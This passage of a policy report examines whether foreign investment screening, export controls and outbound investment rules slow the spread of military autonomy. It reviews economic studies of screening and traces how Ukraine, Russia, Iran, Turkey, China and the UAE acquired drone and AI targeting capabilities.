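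Brown and Singh also worried about students. They estimated that Chinese citizens made up a quarter of graduate students in science and engineering at American universities, and wrote that nearly all would take their skills home. The second claim was probably a large exaggeration, since National Science Foundation surveys have found that most Chinese doctoral graduates in these fields stay in the United States for at least five years. Similarly, Imbrie and Fedasiuk report in *Untangling the Web* that only a third of the 462 members of an association of Chinese scholarship winners in Britain had returned to China.

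An expert can pass on know-how without moving home. According to Brown and Singh, a Chinese programme called Spring Light pays scientists and engineers abroad to return for short periods of teaching or laboratory work. A visit of a few weeks would be too short to build a drone team, but it might save an existing team months of work on a particular fault.

### Bankrupt companies

A company that runs out of money may have to sell its technology quickly to the highest bidder. When A123 Systems, an American battery maker with military contracts, went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it at auction for about $257 million. CFIUS cleared the purchase. Navitas, an American company, bought the defence business separately for about $2 million.

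FIRRMA confirmed that CFIUS can review deals that arise from a bankruptcy. But CFIUS may be unable to review a sale of only some of the assets, such as patents or an archive of flight video, because these may not amount to a business. Export controls still apply to any listed technology among them, but the trustee running the sale has a duty to the creditors and may have no engineer left who knows what is on the company's servers.

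### Published code and open-weight models

Anyone can use published know-how, whoever owns the company that produced it. The drones Ukraine used in Operation Spiderweb ran on ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that hobbyists began developing in the late 2000s. ArduPilot can hold a drone steady and fly it along a route, so a new drone maker doesn't have to write that software.

Governments have long collected published research. Brown and Singh cite a count of 412 major science and technology intelligence institutes in China in 1985, with 60,000 workers who collected, translated and analysed foreign material. The internet has made this much cheaper.

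Some AI developers publish open-weight models, which users can download, run and retrain on their own computers. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. The tool answered questions and did not control weapons. But an army that retrains an open model needs far less data and computing power than one that trains a model from scratch.

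Kilcrease notes that American export controls exempt unclassified software and technology that the owner has made public without restrictions. She expected many of the most powerful models to be open, but the strongest American ones have stayed closed, and Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models. Foreign armies would therefore still have many models to choose from if the United States set new limits on publication. Published models and code do not include a company's test failures or combat video, so a buyer might still want to acquire the company to get them.

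### Export controls on knowledge

Export controls apply to most of these routes and can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an American company shows listed source code to a foreign employee in California, the law generally treats this as an export to the employee's home country (a "deemed export"). Foreign-owned laboratories have to follow the same rules.

For weapons, the State Department also controls "defence services", which include training foreigners and helping them with design. An American engineer who joins a foreign missile maker may need the department's permission even if he takes no files. No investment screening law restricts individuals in this way.

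Export controls depend on what is on the lists. Brown and Singh called the controls backward-looking, because officials mostly list products, while a venture fund invests years before a product exists. Officials also come under pressure to define each item narrowly so that American companies can keep exporting. Negotiating with other countries to adopt the same control can take the United States up to three years.

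The Commerce Department tried to address this early. In 2018, as Bromley and Brockmann describe, it asked companies and researchers which emerging technologies were essential to national security, and proposed 14 broad categories that included artificial intelligence, robotics and navigation. The controls that followed were much narrower. One from January 2020 covered certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. The drone rules of August 2026 loosened controls.

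The company that makes a product must classify it, and a start-up with ten employees may have nobody who understands the lists. Brown and Singh point out that enforcement officials do not seek out such companies.

### American investment abroad

Outbound investment rules cover domestic investors' money going into foreign companies. In 2020 the Chinese AI company 4Paradigm won a contract to supply battlefield command software to a military academy. A few months later, Goldman Sachs and Sequoia Capital China helped it raise $700 million, according to the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Biden administration concerned about U.S. investments in Chinese tech companies*. Sequoia's Chinese affiliate invested $76 million in all, using money from American limited partnerships (Chief Investment Officer's *US Venture Capital Firms’ China Investments Scrutinized by Congress*), which was legal at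 the time.

Venture investors give advice, introduce customers and help to recruit managers, and American officials did not want Chinese military suppliers to have that help. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 restrict investments by Americans in Chinese companies that work on certain semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence. For AI, the rules set two levels:

- **Prohibited:** investments in developers of AI systems that are exclusively for, or that the developer intends for, military use, such as target identification or weapons control. The same applies to government intelligence and mass surveillance, and to any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological.
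- **Reported to the Treasury:** investments in developers of other AI systems designed for military use or intended to control robots, among other purposes, and of other models trained with more than 10^23 operations.

These tests suit military autonomy better than the AI entries in the new EU screening regulation do, because they can cover a small drone model based on its purpose. Their weakness is that an investor has to find out the purpose, and a Chinese start-up that sells drone software to farms may not mention that an army has asked for a demonstration.

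The rules also cover joint ventures and some new subsidiaries. This matters because American companies sometimes take their know-how to China themselves. Ernst and Moolenaar (2025), two Republican committee chairs in Congress, cite a study of federally funded small businesses that found that China had lured American firms into setting up Chinese subsidiaries and then exploited them.

In December 2025 Congress wrote controls on outbound investment into law. The act adds hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the covered technologies, and Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, and Venezuela under the Maduro government to the covered countries. It gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new regulations, and the 2025 rules apply until the new ones replace them. Neither the act nor the 2025 rules cover the UAE, so they do not restrict Anduril's venture with EDGE.

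### Contractors that hold secrets

The Defense Department has its own rules for companies that need access to classified information. These companies must report their foreign owners, lenders and customers. If officials find that foreigners own, control or influence a company, it gets no clearance until it has dealt with the risk. For a small stake, a board resolution that denies the investor access to classified information may be enough. A majority owner may have to give its voting rights to American proxy holders.

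These rules go further than screening because they cover influence through loans and large contracts as well as shares, and officials keep checking for as long as the company holds a clearance. They also affect how start-ups raise money. Bloomberg Law's *Regulators Sharpen Risk Focus on National Security R&D Investment* advises founders to consider, before accepting an investment, whether it could bring burdensome conditions later.

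However, these rules do not apply to a company without classified work, so Neurala could ignore them when it accepted Haiyin's money. In 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to extend ownership checks to many unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, but exempted most commercial products. An autonomy company may develop its most valuable software long before it signs a contract of that size.

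### Proposals for closing the gaps

Kilcrease proposes a separate list of emerging technologies that would count as critical for investment screening without needing an export licence. CFIUS could then review a Chinese fund's minority stake in a drone software start-up even if the start-up's product is not on any ordinary control list. She wants officials to use the list rarely, and only for investors from a few high-risk countries, such as those under an American arms embargo.

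The main objection is that a wider list would overwhelm the reviewers. CFIUS handled 229 notices in 2018 and 436 notices and declarations in 2021, and Kilcrease herself describes the committee as under strain. Parties withdrew and refiled 63 cases in 2021, up from 8 in 2015, and such cases tend to be the difficult ones. Her limit on countries answers much of this objection. Chinese investors took part in only 38 of the 347 filings in 2025, so even doubling that number would add modestly to the total. But the limit would also leave out a Gulf fund that shares what it learns with a Chinese partner.

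A second objection is that start-ups would lose capital. Thilo Hanemann, an economist at the research firm Rhodium Group, predicted in 2017 that the technology industry would resist an overly aggressive law. Founders may also avoid a listed field if they expect investors to stay away from it. The United States as a whole seems able to bear the loss of Chinese money. Kilcrease cites official figures showing that new Chinese direct investment fell from $27 billion in 2016 to $294 million in 2021, a year in which investment from the rest of the world recovered well. But companies that make robots could find Chinese money harder to replace, since American venture funds have tended to prefer software, as Brown and Singh noted.

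*Made in America, funded by China*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, proposes requiring funds with stakes in larger defence contractors to reveal limited partners linked to companies that the Pentagon identifies as Chinese military companies. It also proposes giving CFIUS more power to unwind investments in contractors. Disclosure would be a fairly small burden on honest funds and would help officials find indirect holdings. But an investor that already hides behind a company in a third country would probably do so again.

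The draft Pentagon study also proposed letting Chinese graduates stay in the United States after their degrees. This would keep more experience in the country than a longer technology list would, because engineers who leave take their knowledge with them. It would also bring some risk of espionage, which counterintelligence officers would have to manage case by case.

None of these proposals would have solved Neurala's original problem, which was that the Air Force liked its software but did not buy it. A modest contract might have made the Chinese money unnecessary. If the contract had involved classified work, Neurala would also have come under the Pentagon's ownership rules, whether or not its software was on an export control list.

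## Statistical studies of what screening does to investment and innovation

If screening deters foreign investors, start-ups that cannot find enough money at home may do less of the research that governments want to protect. Economists have tried to measure this effect by counting deals, funding rounds and patents and by following share prices. Most find that screening reduces foreign investment, but they know much less about whether it limits what foreign armies learn.

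### How the comparisons work

Most of these studies use a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose foreigners made 100 purchases in an industry in the year before a screening law and 90 in the year after. Over the same period, purchases in a similar industry without screening rose from 100 to 110. Purchases in the screened industry fell by 10, but without the law they would probably have risen by 10, so the estimated effect is a loss of 20 purchases.

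The method assumes that the two industries would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers can check whether they moved in parallel before the law, but cannot rule out that something else, such as a trade dispute, hit only the screened industry at the same time as the law.

The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. They account for chance variation but not for bias from a badly chosen comparison.

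### Blocked takeovers and patents

*Shielding or Stifling?* (He, Huang and Jia, 2025) examines whether a blocked takeover discourages other companies in the same industry. Founders often hope to sell their company to a larger one, and they have less reason to develop a technology if foreign bidders can't buy the company.

The sample consists of 2,118 young, venture-funded American companies in sectors that CFIUS considered critical, from 2008 to 2017. He and colleagues searched news reports for foreign purchases that the President had prohibited or the parties had withdrawn during a CFIUS investigation, and found twelve. They counted a company as affected from the year after the first such report in its industry.

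Affected companies produced 18 per cent fewer patents (range 5 to 29 per cent) than similar companies in other critical industries, and the decline lasted about three years. Patenting fell by 26 per cent (13 to 37 per cent) in the field where a company had patented most, and other inventors cited its patents there less often. Patents in fields new to the company rose by about a third, but the range for that estimate includes zero.

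The main weakness is the list of twelve deals. None of the targets made drones or robots. The electronics, machinery and technical services industries all count as affected because of a single case in 2008, when Huawei and Bain Capital tried to buy the network equipment maker 3Com. The data also start in 2008, so the only baseline for these industries is the year of the financial crisis.

Aircraft and cars share an industry code, so a drone maker counts as affected because of a Chinese bid for Hummer, the off-road vehicle brand. But that bid failed in 2010 because Chinese regulators did not approve it. Another deal on the list, the Russian company Digital Sky Technologies' purchase of the messaging service ICQ, went through.

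The uncertainty is probably wider than published, because He and colleagues treated each company as a separate case, although a blocked deal affects a whole industry at once. They count 14 affected industries, but their list of deals contains only ten. Blocked takeovers may well discourage research, but the 18 per cent figure is a poor guide to what would happen if a government blocked the sale of a drone company.

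He and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of takeover targets. Shi and Li (2023) suggest that protection from foreign takeovers lets managers grow complacent and waste research money, so companies innovate less efficiently. Wajda and Aguilera (2021) find that screening laws reduce research spending, by an amount that depends on how well the country is governed. He and colleagues do not report the size of either effect. They doubt that complacency is as much of a problem in start-ups, which are small and have few layers of managers.

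### Acquisitions in 43 countries

Eichenauer and Wang (2024), in *Mild Deglobalization*, studied foreign purchases of whole companies and smaller stakes in 43 countries between 2007 and 2022. They recorded when each country began to screen each industry, then compared newly screened industries with the same industries in other countries and with other industries in the same country. This comparison removes the effect of many national and worldwide trends.

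Screening reduced the number of deals by about 12 per cent across all 43 countries (range 1 to 21 per cent). Among European countries that screened at least one industry, the fall was 16 per cent (6 to 25 per cent). The fall appeared in the year the law took effect and the year after, then faded. Deals between countries in the EU and the European Free Trade Association, which are mostly exempt from screening, did not fall, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the decline elsewhere.

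The fall in foreign deals came from purchases of less than half of a company's shares, while purchases of half or more increased. Since majority owners can usually learn more, foreign investors could make fewer deals and still gain access to more technology.

Eichenauer and Wang could not see which deals officials reviewed or why investors stayed away. Governments block only a few deals a year, so most of the missing investors must have given up or never tried. Some may have expected a refusal because they wanted sensitive technology. Others may have had harmless plans but disliked the legal fees and delay. Eichenauer and Wang think the second group is important, but they cannot separate it from the first.

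They also cite a 2021 study by Albori and colleagues, which found no fall in foreign direct investment after screening in 17 countries. The two results may be compatible because Albori and colleagues measured the flow of money, and the minority deals that disappeared were probably small.

Eichernauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turynam, in *Investment Screening and Venture Capital*, report a significant fall in cross-border venture deals in Europe over the same period. The effect was stronger for financial investors than for strategic ones, which invest for reasons such as access to technology. A security official would want nearly the opposite. A fund that only seeks returns can easily avoid the paperwork by investing in another country, but a company that wants a particular technology may put up with it.

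### American start-ups after the 2018 reform

Fiona Paine's 2025 working paper *Not on terra firma* compares American industries affected by the 2018 reform, FIRRMA, with unaffected ones. According to the summary of its results in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025), Chinese venture firms funded about 39 per cent fewer start-ups in the affected industries, relative to the others, and the total number of start-ups that received venture money there fell by 10 per cent.

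Chinese investors had taken part in only about a tenth of funding rounds in these industries. Even if none of the start-ups they dropped had found another backer, their withdrawal would explain a fall of only about 4 per cent. American venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones also cut back, by 29 per cent relative to their investments outside the United States. They had lost partners who shared the risk and could help a start-up enter the Chinese market.

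The summary gives no standard errors, so it is unclear how precise these figures are. Tariffs and general hostility between the two governments also grew in 2018 and may have hurt sensitive industries more than the comparison group, which would make the effect of screening harder to isolate. Much of the detailed evidence comes from biotechnology, where a Chinese investor can help arrange drug trials in China. A company that makes navigation software for drones may need its Chinese partners less.

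Other work examines whether the effects depend on the buyer's nationality. *Selective Scrutiny*, a study of technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023, finds that Chinese buyers cut back sharply after the reform while buyers from allied countries did not. In *Are Chinese Acquirers Discriminated against in Cross-border Mergers and Acquisitions?*, Chen, Li and Wang conclude from publicly reported CFIUS cases that the committee treated Chinese buyers unfairly and deterred later deals. But the public record doesn't include the intelligence that officials had about each buyer, so it is weak evidence of unfairness.

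### What screening costs the target company

A buyer usually pays more than the market price to take over a company. Investors consider the chance of such a premium when they value shares, so a law that removes foreign bidders can lower a company's value even if nobody has made an offer.

Eichenauer and Wang cite a 2020 study by Frattaroli, who found that a French screening decree reduced the value of the companies it covered and thought the lost takeover premium might be the reason. *Financial Protectionism, M&A Activity, and Shareholder Wealth*, by Godsell, Lel and Miller, examined foreign takeovers and share prices around the 2007 American reform. Eichenauer and Wang cite it as evidence that such laws can greatly reduce foreign acquisitions.

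Connell and Huang (2014), also cited by Eichenauer and Wang, found that when the government prohibited a foreign acquisition, the shares of American competitors rose by about 2 per cent more than expected. This need not contradict the fall in patents, because a large listed company benefits when a foreign rival fails to enter its market, while a start-up loses a possible buyer. Studies of share prices leave out most young autonomy companies because they are not listed on a stock exchange.

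### The 79 per cent figure

International Policy Digest's *In AI, U.S. Economic Statecraft Must Fire on all Cylinders* gives a much larger figure, without a source. It states that FIRRMA, together with trade and intellectual property tensions, caused Chinese investment in American technology firms to fall by 79 per cent in 2018.

The closest match is a figure from the data company S&P Global, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Trade war is killing overseas investment by Chinese, US tech companies* (2019). It shows an 80 per cent fall, but only for chips and hardware. Chinese-linked investment in American software and services rose that year, mainly because a group that included Tencent put $8 billion into Uber.

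Other counts differ. The table adds figures from Mergermarket, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese acquisitions of US companies plunge 95 per cent in 2018* (2019), and from Rhodium Group, reported in Hotel Business' *U.S. Sees Sharp Decline in Investment from China* (2019).

| Chinese investment in the United States | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Change from 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
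| Chips and hardware (S&P Global) | – | $1.03bn | $0.20bn | −80% |
| Acquisitions of technology companies (Refinitiv) | – | $1.75bn | $0.69bn | −61% |
| Acquisitions in all industries (Mergermarket) | $55.3bn | $8.7bn | $3.0bn | −66% |
| Completed acquisitions and new facilities, all industries (Rhodium) | $46bn | $29bn | $4.8bn | −84% |

The President signed FIRRMA on 13 August 2018, and the first rules on small stakes took effect that November. By Mergermarket's count, almost nine-tenths of the fall from the 2016 peak came before 2018. Rhodium Group's figures fall later, probably because it counts deals when they close, which can be many months after the parties agree. But even its *Arrested Development* (2018), a review of the first half of 2018, found few pending deals while the law was still before Congress.

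China's own capital controls, which Beijing had tightened since 2016, explain much of the decline in Chinese investment. Beijing also made some of the largest investors, including HNA, Anbang and Wanda, sell most of what they had bought, according to Rhodium Group's *Two-Way Street* (2019). These conglomerates had mainly bought hotels, property and entertainment companies, so their retreat is weak evidence of any change in technology investment.

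Chinese direct investment fell by 40 per cent in the EU in 2018 and by 84 per cent in the United States. If China's capital controls had the same effect in both places, something specific to the United States caused the larger fall there, which may include tariffs, CFIUS reviews under the old law and fear of the new one. The comparison is crude, because Chinese companies bought different things in the two markets and European governments were becoming stricter too.

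Regulators directly stopped 14 Chinese deals worth about $4 billion in North America in 2018, according to fDi Intelligence's *Chinese FDI into US slumps as tensions grow*. That is about a sixth of the $24 billion fall in Rhodium's figures. Rod Hunter, a trade lawyer at Baker McKenzie, suggested that investors had overreacted, perhaps because they confused the trade conflict with investment policy.

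The new law's effect is easier to see in venture funding. Chinese venture investment in the United States reached a record $3.1 billion in 2018, when CFIUS could not yet review most small stakes. State-owned Chinese investors were making about five such deals a month in the middle of the year and almost none by February 2019, according to *Chinese investment in US startups peaks but tremendous uncertainty ahead*, a Reuters report on Rhodium's data. China's capital controls probably did not cause such a sudden stop, because they were already more than two years old. The trade dispute and a slowdown in China's technology sector may have contributed.

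### Fewer deals and what a foreign army learns

None of these studies gives a separate estimate for robotics, AI or defence companies, and none measures what a foreign military learned. For example, a fund that abandons its plan to buy 12 per cent of a drone software firm is no longer included in the deal count, but it can still introduce two of the firm's engineers to an employer in the fund's home country.

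Patents are also a poor measure of whether screening keeps know-how from foreigners. A fall in American patents is a loss to the United States, but it does not show that anyone abroad knows less. Patents are public, so a foreign engineer can read them without investing in anything. The source code and test records that an army would want mostly stay secret.

The closest evidence comes from a 2024 study by Akcigit and colleagues, which Paine and colleagues describe. It covers foreign companies' investments in American start-ups from 1976 to 2015. After an investment, patenting in the start-up's field increased in the investor's home country, and the investor became more likely to cite the start-up's patents. For Chinese investors, the effect was two to three times the average. This suggests that investors learn from the companies they fund. But a company may invest in a field because it already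 plans to work there, in which case its patents would have increased anyway.

Paine also found that before the 2018 reform, American and Chinese biotech start-ups with the same Chinese investor tended to make progress on similar treatments together. Afterwards the link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. Paine could observe this because drug development leaves a record of its stages, whereas armies do not publish a comparable record of their drones.

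Economists have no measure of the security benefit of screening, so they have to assume one. Akcigit and colleagues calculated that higher barriers to foreign corporate investors could be worthwhile if the knowledge those investors took home did security damage equal to 2.3 per cent of American GDP, a figure based on past spending on nuclear deterrence. If the assumed damage is more modest, lower barriers are better in their model.

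To do better, researchers would need to know when foreign armies acquired particular abilities, such as flying a drone to its target without a satellite signal. Captured drones could provide some of this information, since engineers can compare their software and parts with a Western company's designs. Researchers would also need board papers and data-room logs to learn what each investor could see, and records of where the company's engineers later worked. CFIUS has some of these records in its confidential files, and researchers with security clearances could match them to intelligence on foreign weapons.

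Deals that officials block are more dangerous than those they clear, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Researchers would still need to find borderline cases, in which officials made different decisions about similar buyers and similar companies. There may be only a few such cases a year in military autonomy, too few for a precise estimate even if governments pooled their files.

The conditions in CFIUS mitigation agreements would be easier to study. CFIUS could pick agreements at random for extra inspections, then compare how many breaches inspectors find with how many the other companies report themselves. This would show how often companies break their conditions without telling anyone, though not what a foreign army had learned.

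## How military autonomy has spread, and whether screening slowed it

Few countries with military autonomy got it by buying foreign companies. Drone wrecks, military parades and arms sales give a fair idea of which countries have it, and often of where they got it, though nobody outside government can see what a foreign army learned from a company it bought.

### Who fields it

In June 2025 neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, although both had worked on machine vision since at least mid-2023. About a year later, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described autonomous drones "pummeling Russian supply lines". By August 2026 more than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on AI drones, according to defence ministry figures on the news site ForUA.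 Soldiers could get 46 of their products through a state online marketplace, including modules for target recognition and automatic final guidance.

Most of these products do not make a drone an autonomous weapon. Typically the pilot picks a target, and the software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres even if jamming cuts the radio link. People still fly most drones in the war by remote control (*The Tragedy of Productivity*, 2025). *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, September 2026) still described the drones on both sides as semi-autonomous, but considered it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones could be fighting within a few years. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

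Russia's V2U drone may already have operated with full autonomy. Ukrainian specialists found mobile network modems in V2Us recovered in June and July 2025, but no modem or other external communication system in those recovered in October and November. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat. The missing modem is strong evidence that no operator intervened in flight, though someone could have loaded a particular target before launch.

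The evidence that V2Us search for and attack targets in groups is weaker. In May 2025 seven of them reportedly left their planned route, circled over vehicles and civilians, and then attacked together. But V2Us still carried modems that summer, so an operator may have been involved.

Ukraine has also moved some front-line duties from soldiers to ground robots, according to *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role* (Kakissis, 2026). *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) describes Ukrainian forces retaking territory by combining air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming. Operators still drive many of the ground robots remotely, so the number of robots is a poor measure of how autonomous they are.

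China showed seven new types of drone at its parade in September 2025, including aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, according to Janes, a defence intelligence company. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, interpreted changes in one stealth drone as a sign that China plans to deploy it at scale. The parade is good evidence that China can build the airframes, but it doesn't show how well the software works.

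Autonomous attacks may have begun before the full-scale war in Ukraine. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to an operator. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this one of the first documented cases of machines making targeting decisions without direct human control. But the panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in Libya, and the manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack.

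### How Ukraine and Russia got there

Ukraine had a small drone industry before 2022 and expanded it through private companies. Many of its attack drones run on Betaflight, an open-source flight control program, according to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026). Ukrainian makers have bought most of their motors, cameras and batteries from China. They have also worked with foreign companies. The Hornet, one of the drones attacking Russian supply lines, comes from Swift Beat, an American company led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

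Every flight in the war also produces video that engineers can use to train the software. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI has raised the strike accuracy of small piloted drones from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. The two figures probably come from different drones, pilots and jamming conditions, so the software may not account for the whole increase.

Russia took a similar route with much less foreign help. Civilian engineers and volunteers developed the Molniya attack drone in garages, using foam, plywood and commercial electronics, and the government then paid for mass production. After an operator marks a target, the Molniya's software follows whatever stands out and moves in the camera picture. It can't distinguish a tank from a bus, but it can finish the attack without a radio link. Bondar puts the initial cost of a Molniya at about $300, compared with around $50,000 for the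 Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian attack drone. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 twin-engined Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

The V2U is more ambitious but also uses parts and software that anyone can get. Its computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin module on a Chinese circuit board, and it reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free object-recognition program. In a Ukrainian investigation, the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026) traced some of the people behind Russian guidance software. One was a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology who spoke in 2022 about drone navigation without GPS and was later named on patents for recognising military vehicles automatically.

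Bondar also counted 705 processors, memory chips and sensors relevant to AI in the Ukrainian database of parts from Russian drones. American companies made about 56 per cent of them, and Chinese companies less than 9 per cent. After Western sanctions cut direct sales, many such parts reached Russia through China and Hong Kong, so China's role in supplying them is larger than its share of production suggests.

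In 2010, before these sanctions, Russia also bought a licence to assemble the Israeli Searcher surveillance drone, which it called the Forpost. It later built a version with Russian parts. The Israeli government approved the licence deal, which transferred production know-how without the sale of a company.

### Iran, Turkey, China and the UAE

Sanctions have given Iran little chance to buy Western technology companies, but it has studied captured American drones and used commercial electronics. The engine of its Shahed-136 attack drone closely resembles a small German aircraft engine. Iran first sold finished Shaheds to Russia, then gave Russia the technical help it needed to build them at a factory in Alabuga.

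Russian engineers have since improved the drones' navigation and resistance to jamming, and have added computer vision to some of them. Bondar cites reports from 2026 that Iran has used Russian-made versions against the United Arab Emirates. The design, the production methods and some of the improvements thus moved between two governments over which Western screening had no authority.

Turkey bought Israeli drones in the 2000s, but the United States would not sell it armed ones, so Turkey developed its own. Selçuk Bayraktar, the chief technology officer of Baykar, studied at the University of Pennsylvania and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before working on the company's military drones. Baykar's TB2 drone at first used an Austrian engine and a Canadian camera. Canada stopped exporting the camera in 2020 because Azerbaijan had used TB2s in Nagorno-Karabakh, but the Turkish company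 Aselsan soon had its own camera ready. More than 30 countries have since ordered the TB2. Baykar was already one of the world's leading makers of armed drones when it bought Piaggio in Italy.

China bought a finished autonomous weapon, Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone, in the 1990s, long before its investments in start-ups raised concern. A Chinese manufacturer later exhibited a very similar weapon. China also has DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, which a student founded in 2006 after building flight controllers at a university in Hong Kong. Chinese investors bought foreign companies with relevant skills, such as Alpi and KUKA, but no public evidence connects any drone in the 2025 parade to these purchases.

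The UAE relied much more on acquisitions, through EDGE's purchases in Estonia, Switzerland and Brazil. It also bought armed drones from China after the United States refused to sell it any, and it is now building Omen with Anduril. It had money but few experienced engineers, so it had more reason than Turkey or Ukraine to buy whole teams.

Of these six producers, only the UAE seems to have gained much of its know-how by buying companies. Screening may have helped deter the others. But Turkey and Russia had years to buy Western drone and software start-ups before most countries tightened their laws around 2018, and neither is known to have obtained an important part of its drone technology that way.

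### Experience that is hard to copy

The best argument that screening slows the spread of weapons comes from research on why countries fail to copy them. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare Germany's attempt to match the British navy before the First World War with China's attempt to imitate American stealth fighters. They argue that weapons are now far harder to copy because they have become much more complex, despite globalisation and cyber espionage.

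Part of the difficulty is that much of the know-how is tacit, learned through practice and never fully written down, and it is spread among a great many people. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli listed tiny mistakes that can ruin an aircraft, such as impurities in a turbine blade, an error in the flight software, or too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld. Stolen drawings may not cover any of these. China had worked on one type of fighter engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in a decade, but according to Gilli its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

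In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A foreign government can still buy unwritten knowledge by acquiring a company, because it gets the people who made the mistakes and found the solutions, already working together. If that is the only quick way to get their experience, blocking the sale forces the buyer to spend years developing its own.

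The same research gives a reason to doubt this. If thousands of people at hundreds of suppliers hold the know-how for a stealth fighter, buying one company gets only a small part of it. The Gillis point out that China lagged despite massive foreign direct investment. That evidence is not decisive, though, because it mostly concerns foreign companies that built factories in China. A Chinese company that buys an American engineering team and sends its own staff to work with it may learn much more.

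The difficulty of copying has not stopped China for good either. The West restricted arms-related exports after the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, so China turned to Russia, Ukraine and Israel for aviation technology. According to 19FortyFive, a defence news site, these efforts were producing results a quarter of a century later. Erickson (2024) reports that the Pentagon now considers China's air force to be "rapidly approaching technology typical of U.S. standards". After two new Chinese combat aircraft appeared at the end of 2024, The Strategist's *Something old, something new* (2025) argued that nobody should still think China just copies the West.

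Closing the Western route may well have delayed China's fighters, perhaps by many years. Nobody can tell how much of the delay came from the restrictions rather than the difficulty of the work, which China would have faced anyway.

### Cheap parts and other routes

The Gillis also applied their argument to drones, where events have contradicted it. Their 2016 article, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, concluded that concerns about the spread of drone warfare ["appear significantly exaggerated"]. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said that reliable drones were much harder to develop than most people admitted, that basic countermeasures could defeat them, and that most countries lacked the communications networks to operate them.

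This was a reasonable description of large drones that fly for a day and send back video by satellite. A small attack drone needs far less, because it only has to fly once, for perhaps half an hour, and its manufacturer can accept many failures if each drone costs a few hundred dollars. Autonomy also removes one of the obstacles Gilli mentioned, because a V2U without a modem needs no communications network.

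Righetti and Boulanin write that "any motivated individual or group" can now make mobile weapons from open-source designs and shop-bought parts. Islamic State was modifying commercial drones and using open-source software almost a decade ago. Righetti and Boulanin add that even experts can find published code hard to reuse without proper tests and documentation. A team that has already solved those problems is therefore still valuable, but an army at war can test hundreds of drones a week and solve the problems itself.

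Some of the underlying ideas are also old. In the 1980s, the American Tomahawk missile was already comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, according to the Molfar investigation. Now a cheap computer can do this on a small drone.

If a government closes one route to this technology, the buyer usually has another. Turkey replaced the Canadian camera, and Russia got its American chips through third countries. Bondar cites 2024 reporting that India had become the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, after China, partly through shipments of servers with Nvidia chips. Russian developers also adapt open-weight models from both Western and Chinese companies. Blocking a foreign stake in one navigation start-up would have made little difference to any of this.

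Tacit knowledge still matters for small drones, but much of it concerns how to use them. In Russia, volunteers set up drone schools in about 20 cities, where engineers could watch soldiers try out new systems. The defence ministry then set up Rubicon, a combat unit whose operators also teach at the front. In *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, an expert at the institute attributes more of Ukraine's recent success to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery than to the drones themselves. A foreign investor cannot acquire a unit like Rubicon by buying a drone manufacturer.

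### Which argument fits which technology

The two arguments are mostly about different machines, so they conflict less than they seem to. Russia has examples of both kinds. Kronshtadt, its best-known developer of large drones, had promised since 2021 that one operator would be able to command a swarm. There is no public evidence that it ever fielded such a swarm, and Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down its Orion drone. By August 2025, observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. During the same years, volunteers used plywood and cheap cameras to develop a drone that Russia now launches by the thousand.

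| Technology | How hard is it to build without a foreign team? | Could screening delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final guidance for small attack drones | Easy, with free software and commercial parts | Hardly |
| Navigation by camera without satellites | Moderate, since the methods are public but reliability takes testing | A little |
| Coordinated swarms under jamming | Hard, with few proven systems | Possibly |
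| Armed ground and walking robots | Hard, because machinery, sensors and software must work together on rough ground | Probably |
| Specialised sensors and chips | Hard, if few laboratories can make them | Probably |
| Stealthy combat drones with jet engines | Very hard, and many suppliers hold the know-how | Yes in principle, but few such companies are for sale |

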